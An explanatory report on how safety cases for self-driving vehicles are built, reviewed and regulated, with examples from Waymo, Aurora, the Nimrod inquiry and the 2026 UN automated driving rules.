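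**Positive support** comes from the argument and its evidence. Authors should make each step deductive where they can, by stating hidden conditions as separate claims. In the left-turn argument, 30,000 encounters without a missed vehicle supported a low miss rate only if the encounters were independent and typical of dusk in the ODD. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would state that condition as a claim and support it. Reviewers then judge the whole argument as either sound or unsound.

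A reviewer can still use probability to weigh individual items of evidence, by comparing how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. In the earlier example of two tests that shared a simulator, passing the first multiplied the odds of safety by ten, and passing the second by only 1.24. A reviewer can use such ratios without calculating a probability for the top claim.

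**Negative evidence** comes from people who try to prove the case wrong. They record each defeater (a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be mistaken) and how the case's authors answered it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the case should be accepted only if no remaining doubt could credibly change the decision.

**Residual doubts** are those nobody can resolve, such as whether the fleet will meet a kind of event no one has imagined. The people who write the safety case have to state these doubts, estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

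This deals with the worst fault of the averaging methods, since the undeveloped goal about pedestrians would make the whole left-turn argument unsound. But reviewers can judge an argument sound because they overlooked a hazard, and a yes-or-no judgement doesn't show how close the decision was. Bloomfield and Rushby allow probabilities to be combined through the argument as a supplementary measure, but this brings back the problem of related doubts.

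Waymo doesn't reduce its case to one number either. In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative roll-up of risks from diverse sources "is not currently achievable". Instead, Waymo's senior staff use judgement to combine the results for the twelve criteria before a release. Some criteria use statistics; the one for predicted collisions, for example, accounts for how confident analysts are in the difference between the ADS and the human benchmark. But no criterion formally outranks the others, and Waymo has not published a level of confidence for the case as a whole. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what value of *t* Waymo's argument would justify, or how many death-free miles it is supposed to replace.

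## Reviewing the case and deciding on release

Before a driverless vehicle goes into service, people have to check its safety case and decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that GSN diagrams show how an argument fits together but offer little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. According to *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026), developers have also put far more effort into writing safety cases than into ways of evaluating them.

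### Checking claims from the bottom up

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with individual claims and the evidence attached to them. The reviewer rates each claim on procedural support, which is whether the developer has specified a process for making the claim true, and on implementation support, which is whether the developer has shown that staff apply the process. For example, a depot might have a good procedure for cleaning sensors but not follow it, or it might have careful mechanics but no procedure, in which case the cleaning could stop when they leave. The reviewer rates the status of each piece of evidence separately.

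Four of the six authors also wrote Waymo's paper on approving releases. They intend the scores mainly for a company's own decisions about what to improve, and they don't consider the method conclusive on its own, because every claim at the bottom of a diagram could be well supported while the argument above them was wrong.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published a best practice for the same task in October 2025. AVSC (2025) offers principles, assessment criteria and examples to help reviewers find gaps and judge uncertainty. It concentrates on the lowest-level claims, which are specific enough to test. According to Blanco (2025), the consortium's members include Waymo, Aurora and Zoox, so assessors who use the document to review these companies apply criteria written by the companies' own group. Developers know the work best, but they have little reason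 to require evidence they would struggle to provide.

Wagner, whose consultancy Edge Case Research assesses safety cases for developers, describes a three-stage method that also covers the argument above those claims. Assessors trace the argument to safety cases that others have already reviewed and evaluate the quality of the evidence. They repeat this during development so the developer can fix gaps early. Wagner has used the method on safety cases from several developers.

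Comparing a new case with an older one can quickly reveal missing topics, but not those that both leave out. One of Wagner's reference cases is the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and Wagner and Carlan wrote the framework of that name at the same consultancy. If they forgot a topic, an assessor who relied only on their work could miss the same gap in a developer's case.

### Scoring one claim

In the earlier example, a robotaxi was stuck on a railway crossing, and its safety case contained no claim that help would arrive in time. Suppose the developer has now added one: "Remote staff answer every request for help from a vehicle on a railway crossing within ten seconds." The findings below and the scale from 0 (no support) to 3 (full support) are invented.

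| Question | What the reviewer finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer specified a sound process? | A written procedure puts these requests at the front of the queue and sets a minimum number of staff per shift | 3 |
| Did staff follow it? | 46 of 50 sampled shifts had enough staff | 2 |
| Does the evidence support the claim as worded? | Staff answered 388 of 400 requests within ten seconds; only three requests came from railway crossings, and all three got a prompt answer | 1 |

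The average is a respectable 2 out of 3, but the claim has almost no support. With only three answers, all prompt, the late rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The other 397 requests show that staff are sometimes late, but not what happens when a request goes to the front of the queue.

The developer could stage 300 requests from crossings at times the staff don't expect. If staff answered all of them promptly, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 requests would be answered late. It would still have to change "every" to "at least 99 per cent" and explain what the car does when an answer is late.

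Whether the evidence is still current also matters. Logs may be complete and accurate but out of date if the company has moved its remote staff to another city since collecting them.

An overall score for a safety case needs the same caution as an average for a claim, because it weights every claim equally. If 490 of 500 claims have full support, the score is 98 per cent whether the other ten concern the brakes or the paintwork.

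### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the official review's summary, states that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The hazard behind the fire was both "Open" and "Unclassified", but BAE Systems gave the Ministry of Defence's project team the impression that the work was complete.

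In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the Nimrod safety case took four years, cost several hundred thousand pounds, and was signed off by officials during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The safety case did not cause the fire, which resulted from design flaws that were decades old, but preparing it was the best opportunity to find them.

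MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. An automated driving company could develop this culture too, especially if its safety case has hundreds of claims and a launch date is approaching.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them short, and concentrating on the worst hazards. He also wanted the armed services or their regulator to write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For a robotaxi, those people would include mechanics, remote assistants and test drivers.

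The evidence for these remedies is mostly testimony. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. That is encouraging, but there is little empirical research on how much any form of safety case helps. Robotaxi companies that run their own fleets can easily involve their operators, but confirmation bias is harder to avoid when the same company designs the system, operates it and argues that it is safe.

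### Confirmation bias and defeaters

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) notes that certification schemes differ greatly in how people decide that a risk is acceptable and what evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she sees, because people writing a safety case look for evidence that supports the conclusion they started with. She is also concerned that regulators may adopt the writers' way of thinking when they should be challenging it.

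Rewriting the instructions to safety case authors probably won't remove confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. The usual remedy, which Assurance 2.0 also includes, is to assign someone to attack the case by looking for defeaters.

A reviewer might challenge the claim about railway crossings by arguing that a power cut could disable traffic lights and make many robotaxis ask for help at once. Suppose 20 staff are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. If all 20 have just started on other requests, a car on a crossing waits almost 30 seconds, even at the front of the queue. The written procedure, which scored 3, is therefore inadequate. The developer could let urgent requests interrupt others or always keep two people free,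 and then test the new procedure with a simulated power cut. If the developer replies only that power cuts are rare, the reviewer should leave the defeater open.

Kumar, Bagalwadi and McMurran (2026), in *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development*, describe a similar approach, which they call dialectic. Engineers at a company called 3SK developed a safety case by looking for counterarguments and weak assumptions as well as supporting evidence. Kumar and colleagues report that this revealed important safety gaps the engineers would otherwise have missed. The result is promising, but it comes from people assessing their own method. A stronger test would be to give the same safety case to two similar teams, have only one use the dialectic approach, and compare what they find.

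Authors who choose the defeaters (objections) for their own safety case may pick ones they can answer. A long list of resolved objections would then make the case look stronger than it is. Someone other than the author should therefore raise the objections and decide when the developer has answered them.

### Errors in published arguments

Reviewers also have to look for errors in reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, examines three of eight publicly available safety arguments, chosen because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two of the researchers read the three arguments independently, recorded every step they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

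| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Reviewer A's total for the waste store includes one step that both reviewers later accepted as sound. The two air traffic cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

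Most of the errors in the first case involved irrelevant support. For instance, four statements were meant to support a claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them showed only that someone had specified parts of it. A developer would make the same mistake if it argued that its remote assistants were competent because a training manual existed.

The airspace case included an argument that each region was safe, but it did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. MISRA warns about the same error in combining separate claims for the vehicle, its occupants and the road network.

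Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings and earlier work on logic into a checklist of 33 fallacies. One is using results from a model without showing that the model matches the real system, as a developer might do with a simulator. Another is ignoring evidence against a claim. They left out wishful thinking because nobody is likely to write it into an argument, and deliberate deception because they assumed authors are honest.

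The reviewers' disagreement is at least as useful as the checklist. On the first case, reviewer A alone would have missed 14 of the 29 errors, and reviewer B 11. They differed partly because A stopped marking an error that kept recurring, but they also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous. A developer that asks only one person to review its argument should expect that person to miss many errors.

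### Independent assessment

An assessor from outside the company should be less committed to the product, but the developer usually chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who wants more work has a reason to be agreeable. The developer can also limit which questions the assessor may ask.

IET's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* sets out how an independent safety assessor (ISA) should work. Before examining the argument, the evidence and the judgement that the risk is acceptable, the assessor studies the system and its importance for safety, decides how rigorous the assessment needs to be, and writes a plan. The guidance also recommends involving assessors during design, because what they learn then may support or refute claims in the finished case. However, assessors who have spent two years with a project may find it harder to recommend stopping it.

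Independent review did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) assigned part of the blame to QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was the independent adviser on the safety case. BAE Systems had misled QinetiQ about how complete the work was, but detecting that was a large part of QinetiQ's job.

There are also reasons to think that paid assessors can do good work. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014) discussion, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias was such a problem, it did not badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. This may be partly because those engineers can compare a design with detailed rules. An assessor of an ADS has fewer rules and must judge whether an argument is convincing, which leaves more room for bias.

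Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to check that the company applied them consistently. They found that the programme followed all of the AVSC guidance and met the requirements of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. The audit took several months and Waymo announced the result in November, weeks after AVSC published its guidance, so TÜV SÜD probably began before the final version was public.

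The TÜV SÜD audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a documented process and follows it. Waymo does not report that TÜV SÜD judged the vehicles safe enough or recalculated any crash rates. In Schnelle and colleagues' scheme, the audit covered procedural and implementation support for the programme as a whole, but did not establish that the evidence supports each claim.

Haddon-Cave lists audits that looked at process and not substance among the common failings of military safety cases. A former railway inspector had similarly told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

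TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, including a site visit of several days, and found that it followed AVSC's practice. Such an audit can confirm that assistants have suitable training, but it may not show how often they give wrong answers. Koopman (2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin whose remote assistant received the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" and wrongly answered no. The robotaxi then drove past the stopped bus.

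### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a new configuration of its software and vehicle is ready for a particular service. Favarò and colleagues describe them in the 2025 paper, and the table groups them by what they test.

| Subject | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety | Causes of hazards, and measures against those that exceed a risk target |
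| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its requirements |
| Conflicts and crashes | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collision rates by severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Vulnerable road user interactions | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
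| | High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries, and the rate at which new ones appear |
| Everyday driving | Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and in traffic |
| Known and new problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements |
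| | Field safety | Dangers that appear while the service is running |

Several criteria cover problems that crash rates don't measure. A robotaxi that stops for no reason beside a motorway entrance can delay an ambulance or cause a crash behind it, even if it hits no one. Waymo therefore sets target rates under its impeded progress criterion for stops near high-speed roads, delays to other vehicles and trips that end with staff retrieving the car.

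Other criteria partly measure how well the company does its own work. In risk management, any risk still rated above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an "Escalated Issue" with a deadline, and someone must review and approve it. If staff rate risks honestly, this should prevent hazards from being left open, as they were on the Nimrod. But a team about to miss its deadline might be tempted to lower a rating from "low" to "very low".

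The twelve criteria are also the main branches of Waymo's safety case. In the case, Waymo argues that each release will meet the top claim of no unreasonable risk if the company applies its methods and governance consistently. This argument isn't an approval of any individual release, so a reviewer who accepted it would still need a release's results to know whether that release had passed. A mistake in the general argument could affect every release.

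Waymo's list of criteria can change. A new measure usually starts as background information and may become a formal criterion once staff have more experience with it. Separate reviews check that the company can support the new service and respond to incidents. Waymo may add more reviews for a major change, such as a new set of sensors.

### Who decides

Waymo reviews the results at three levels. Each method has an owner with the technical knowledge to run it, who recommends a target and reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff considers the reports together and recommends whether to approve the release. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

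A separate team writes the safety case, led by certified safety experts who did not develop or run the methods. The method owners check its descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Separating these roles is a reasonable defence against authors who only want to confirm their own work, but everyone involved works for the same company and has an interest in its success.

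The Safety Board can accept a release, reject it, or accept it with limits. It can exclude driving in a difficult condition, such as dense fog, or introduce the software to a few cars at a time. It can also cap the fleet's mileage and divide the permitted miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands the risks in each. These limits reduce the expected harm by reducing exposure, even though the software stays the same.

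### When the results conflict

Suppose a new release improves the fleet's overall safety but makes it worse at avoiding cyclists. The predicted rates below are invented.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Current release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with cyclists | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| All other crashes | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Collision avoidance tests show the same weakness with cyclists. Compliance with road rules has improved, and no safety issue is overdue. Engineers need four weeks to correct the weakness with cyclists, and the fleet will drive 16 million miles in that time.

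If the board approves the release for the whole fleet, it can expect 1.6 fewer injury crashes in those four weeks, but about 0.5 more crashes with cyclists. Waiting would avoid the extra risk to cyclists but deny other people the benefit. The board would probably have to reject the release under Koopman's rule against substantive risk transfer, since the risk to cyclists rises by 75 per cent. The release would be acceptable if the only criterion were a positive risk balance, because it reduces injury crashes overall.

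The board could also allow the new release on a tenth of the mileage, which would reduce the expected number of extra crashes with cyclists to 0.05. But the board would learn very little from the crash count, because the chance of no injury crash with a cyclist in 1.6 million miles is 94 per cent at the old rate and 89 per cent at the new one. Staff would have to track near-collisions with cyclists instead. Or the board could start the release in places with few cyclists, but it would learn even less about the problem there.

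Waymo's published criteria leave the board to choose among these options. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others and that one failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, but they also report that a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past.

Whoever decides on release has to judge how far to trust the predictions, and whether the collision tests support them independently or rely on the same simulator. They also have to decide how much extra risk to cyclists is acceptable in return for fewer injuries to others, which is a value judgement rather than a technical question. Staff also made judgements earlier, when they chose the targets and decided which results to count as failures.

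The board needs some discretion, because a rigid rule could block a release that fixed a deadly fault but slightly increased the number of improper stops. But the board could also use that discretion to explain away any inconvenient result. It could guard against this by recording, before deployment, which targets the release missed, why the board approved it anyway and what observation would make it reverse the decision. If Waymo published how often it had approved releases that missed a target, outsiders could tell whether the targets had much effect.

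### What developers disclose

Aurora launched its driverless trucking service in April 2025. Writing for the company in *Guiding the Industry*, Beuse (2025) reports that it has since closed safety cases for several releases. At Aurora, closing a case involves supporting its detailed, testable claims with evidence. Beuse gives no test results, list of remaining doubts or examples of claims that failed at first, so readers have to take the company's word that the evidence was sufficient.

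| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the argument | General method | Top four levels of claims |
| Release criteria | Twelve, described in words | Claims, mostly in general terms |
| Pass marks | Few details | Few details |
| Completed case with its evidence | Not public | Not public |
| Outside review | TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its case | Edge Case Research evaluates the structure and claims |

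Beuse says that for years Aurora was the only company to have published its own safety case framework. Waymo says its paper on the twelve criteria gave more detail about safety processes than any other company had shared. Both statements could be true, because Aurora published the claims it tries to support and Waymo published how it approves a release.

If Beuse is right, no other developer with vehicles in service, including the robotaxi operators Waymo and Zoox, had published its framework by October 2025. Beuse has an interest in the comparison, and there is no independent register of safety cases to check the claim against. Favarò and colleagues also mention that Gatik, a developer of self-driving delivery trucks, has announced a framework for assessing its safety case, which is different from publishing the case.

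Companies have good reasons for keeping parts of a safety case private. A list of unresolved cybersecurity weaknesses would help attackers, and test results might reveal designs to competitors. Publishing a summary is a compromise. AVSC (2024) lists core safety topics that developers can use to explain their approach to the public, but a developer could cover every topic without giving any results.

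A more useful summary would include the main pass marks, the results, the remaining doubts and the exact scope of any outside assessment. Greenwell and colleagues provide modest evidence that publication helps. They found 45 errors in three safety cases, which they could review only because the organisations responsible had made the arguments public. Nobody outside Waymo or Aurora can check a completed case for their vehicles in the same way unless the company, or a regulator with the power to demand it, provides a copy.

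## What regulators require and how they check it

Some authorities will soon be able to demand the safety cases that developers keep private. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum of governments adopted rules that make a safety case a condition of approval for automated driving systems. The rules do not apply directly in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### One set of requirements under two treaties

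The forum, known as WP.29, voted twice because its members belong to two different treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports both results.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, with 62 parties | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote in June 2026 | Unanimous, with more than half the parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the United States, Canada and China |
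| Legal effect | Countries that apply it use it to approve vehicles | Each country decides what to put into its own law |
| Recognition of approvals abroad | Yes | No |

The UN Regulation is for type approval. A manufacturer submits a type of vehicle to a national authority, which must approve it before vehicles of that type can be sold. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval without further checks.

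The GTR is a shared text for national lawmakers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), WP.29 expects each signatory to start adopting some or all of it. A country that finds it cannot do so only has to explain why in writing.

The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The parties have six months to object from the treaty notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), so the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027. It would fail only if more than one-fifth of the parties, at least 13 of the 62, objected. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, which does not fit the treaty procedure.

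Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer doesn't have to defend the same safety case in dozens of countries, but each country depends on whichever authority reviewed the case. If nine out of ten authorities would notice a serious gap, a developer that applied to the tenth could still sell the vehicle in all ten countries. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on authorities' competence also applied to authorities that receive approvals from abroad. Britain replied that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

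### What the manufacturer has to show

Under the rules, an ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It must also obey traffic rules, respond to relevant objects and events, and avoid causing collisions. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told WP.29 that the rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

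The manufacturer needs a safety management system for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. In the railway-crossing example, they might look at who sets staffing levels for remote assistance and what the company does after remote staff respond late.

Each automated driving feature also needs its own safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers in the United States, went through the January draft in detail. The case has three main parts:

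- The system description explains what the ADS does and defines its ODD.
- The safety concept explains how the design deals with hazards and failures, for example with a backup system or a manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop.
- The argument connects claims about safety to evidence.

An independent reviewer must examine the safety case, but the draft did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are separate from the development team. Waymo already has such reviewers, so if they were allowed, the requirement would add little to its current practice.

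The Alliance also objects that the draft mixes the argument that a vehicle is safe with proof that it complies with each paragraph. The objection is fair, because a manufacturer can address every paragraph of the draft, or every prompt in UL 4600, without making the vehicle safe.

### Tests and simulation

The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must also show that its simulation toolchain (the programs, models and data used to produce simulated results) is credible enough for the claims it supports.

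Two weeks before the June vote, WP.29 received amendments that call for manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If a simulator reproduces braking well but not the glare of a low sun, the manufacturer could use it to support a claim about stopping distances. An authority that read about those limitations would know to ask for other evidence about detecting pedestrians at dusk.

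The January draft asked for the qualifications of individual staff who work on the toolchain. The Alliance considers this far too prescriptive and wants authorities to judge the simulator's results instead. Where track tests exist, comparing the results with them is stronger evidence than staff qualifications. But simulation is most useful for conflicts that nobody can safely stage, where an authority has less test data for comparison and may have to give some weight to the competence of the people who built the model.

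The rules do not specify how many tests are enough. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and rules of the road, and notes that none of these is adequate alone. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of "sufficient" testing for fallback responses, the actions an ADS takes when it can't continue normally. Manufacturers would justify their choice and number of scenarios, but the revised wording dropped the mention of statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A separate proposal, however, encouraged the use of such methods to decide how many people take part in tests.

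A guidance document went to WP.29 in November. It is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently, but according to the draft, it would create no new obligations. An authority could therefore use it to question a small sample, but the manufacturer could answer that the regulation sets no minimum sample size.

### Reporting after approval

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, notify authorities promptly of critical events, follow up with short-term reports and periodically report wider trends. The vehicles must record safety-related data that investigators can retrieve through an electronic interface.

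The definition of a reportable event affects what authorities learn. The draft included injuries that needed "medical attention" and damage that led to a tow. The Alliance complains that this could cover an injury for which someone buys a bandage at a pharmacy, or a tow needed because a slightly damaged sensor keeps the car from driving. Jang's crash data, in which tows created a false pattern, gives some support to the Alliance's point about towing.

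Authorities could still collect reports of minor events, as long as they did not treat them all as serious crashes. They would also need mileage data. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants US companies to report the miles driven with the ADS engaged, and wants each report to record whether the vehicle had left its ODD and whether remote staff were involved.

### What an authority can do with a weak case

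In the earlier left-turn argument, the claim about crashes with pedestrians and others had no support yet. A type-approval authority that noticed this gap could ask for more evidence and withhold approval until it was satisfied. It could also run its own confirmatory tests, such as having the car turn with a soft dummy on the side-street crossing.

Each country can decide whether to run confirmatory tests, and the authority can choose conditions inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. These tests are better for checking whether a manufacturer's evidence is accurate than for measuring how safe the vehicle is. Suppose an authority repeats 20 scenarios, chosen at random from those the manufacturer reports as passed, and 5 per cent of those reports are wrong. The authority has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If all 20 pass, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer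 than 14 per cent of the reports are wrong.

The assessor also has to think of the missing scenario. In April, SAE proposed stating explicitly that an assessor may identify situations the manufacturer didn't test and request evidence about them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Another SAE proposal would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision its ADS had during approval testing. If the ADS helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem.

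In September 2026, a British paper listed requirements with no corresponding assessment and assessments with no corresponding requirement. The paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also raised the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. The Alliance adds that the draft GTR set no deadline for a decision and provided no way to resolve disagreements or appeal. An authority could therefore delay a good safety case for a long time, while a manufacturer with a poor one could argue that the authority had no clear basis for rejecting it.

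Officials have already started work on a second phase of the rules. In May, the drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects the first versions did not address. By October, British officials were asking whether to set requirements for what an ADS does when expected remote support does not arrive, as in the railway-crossing example.

Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to deciding how to drive. These include limited insight into the model's decisions and difficulty finding the root cause of a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A safety case for such a system would be hard to divide into claims about detection, prediction and planning, so it would probably have to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle.

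### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and do not need federal approval before selling a new model. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls after a model goes on sale. Since 2021, it has also required crash reports for vehicles with an ADS.

If a US developer's safety case had the gap in the left-turn argument, NHTSA might not learn of it until a crash prompted an investigation. A manufacturer would then be responsible for an unsafe vehicle, but would not have broken any federal rule by writing a poor safety case or none.

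Adding the UN requirements to the federal standards would be difficult because US law requires those standards to be objective. A test can show whether a brake stops a car within a set distance, but an inspector must judge whether a safety case's argument is convincing. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could require safety cases through a separate rule on documents and records, and then audit the safety cases. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text, though the text could still influence what regulators regard as good practice.

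For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it opened a year-long consultation on possible topics, including safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance. Voluntary guidance could help companies that already want to write a good safety case, but it would not bind the others.

Two proposals in Congress would go further. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. The BUILD America 250 Act would require safety cases for automated trucks. Aurora already writes them for its trucks, so the requirement would most affect developers that do not.

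### The Zoox exemption and state permits

Several federal standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, but Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption. Federal law allows such exemptions for a limited number of vehicles if, for example, the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards and the exemption is in the public interest.

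Granting an exemption is different from approving a safety case. An exemption excuses a vehicle from particular equipment standards, and there is no federal standard for how well an ADS drives. The law does not require an applicant to present a complete argument about its software, ODD and remote operations, or require NHTSA to endorse one. Zoox's exemption therefore should not be taken as evidence that its cars handle left turns or crowded crossings well. Consumer Reports wants exemptions to be limited, based on evidence and open to scrutiny. It warns against accepting broad claims of "overall safety" in place of enforceable standards.

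States can require permission that the federal government does not. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The department can also withdraw a permit. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

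California could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas a federal recall depends on identifying a defect. Permit rules also vary by state, which developers dislike. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their powers because local officials see how the vehicles behave around schools and emergency crews. In its 2024 survey, 52 per cent of US adults wanted their local government to decide whether and how automated vehicles may use local roads, and 21 per cent did not.

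### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The Act combines two of the top claims discussed earlier.

The Act leaves much of the detail to those principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* includes a draft of them, with sections on careful and competent behaviours, safety outcomes, monitoring and the UN regulation. How strict the British standard is will depend largely on what evidence officials ask manufacturers to provide to show that driving is "careful and competent".

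A separate permit route for automated passenger services opened in 2026, so that companies could run taxi-like and bus-like services before the full authorisation system was ready. For a taxi-like service, the local licensing authority must also consent. A permit covers a particular service in a particular area, whereas type approval covers every vehicle of the same type. Officials can therefore consider local roads and emergency services, but a permit for one city is little evidence that the vehicle is ready for another.

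### The European Union and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has published guidance on applying them, including an appendix on the credibility of simulation.

The EU rules come closer than the UN rules to setting a numerical limit. As adopted in 2022, they require manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. For a robotaxi averaging 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million miles, a third of the average US rate in 2024. For a vehicle averaging 60 mph, it is one death per 600 million miles, so the same hourly rate is much stricter per mile on a motorway than in a city.

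In its comments on a draft of the EU rules, ETSC, a European road safety organisation, said that safety criteria should be based on recent crash data for the same kind of place and service. It warned that old national averages could set far too low a standard for a car that automates only parking. It also wanted the criteria to require automated vehicles to be safer than drivers are today.

China voted for the GTR and has prepared a national regulation based on the draft. Its representative told the UN working party in January that the Chinese text had additional and more detailed provisions to suit China's own system.

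### The dispute over goal-based rules

A goal-based rule states what a manufacturer must achieve and lets it choose the method. Supporters argue that no fixed set of tests could cover open roads. The gaps in Waymo's large scenario set support this argument, and engineers could also tune an ADS to a published list of tests. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the university's Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the UN rules and points out that they apply to any technology and use.

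Critics reply that without a threshold, approval depends on the assessor's skill and the manufacturer's candour. An assessor can examine a missing or unfavourable result only if the manufacturer discloses it or the assessor knows to ask for it. Two competent assessors could also reach opposite decisions from the same results.

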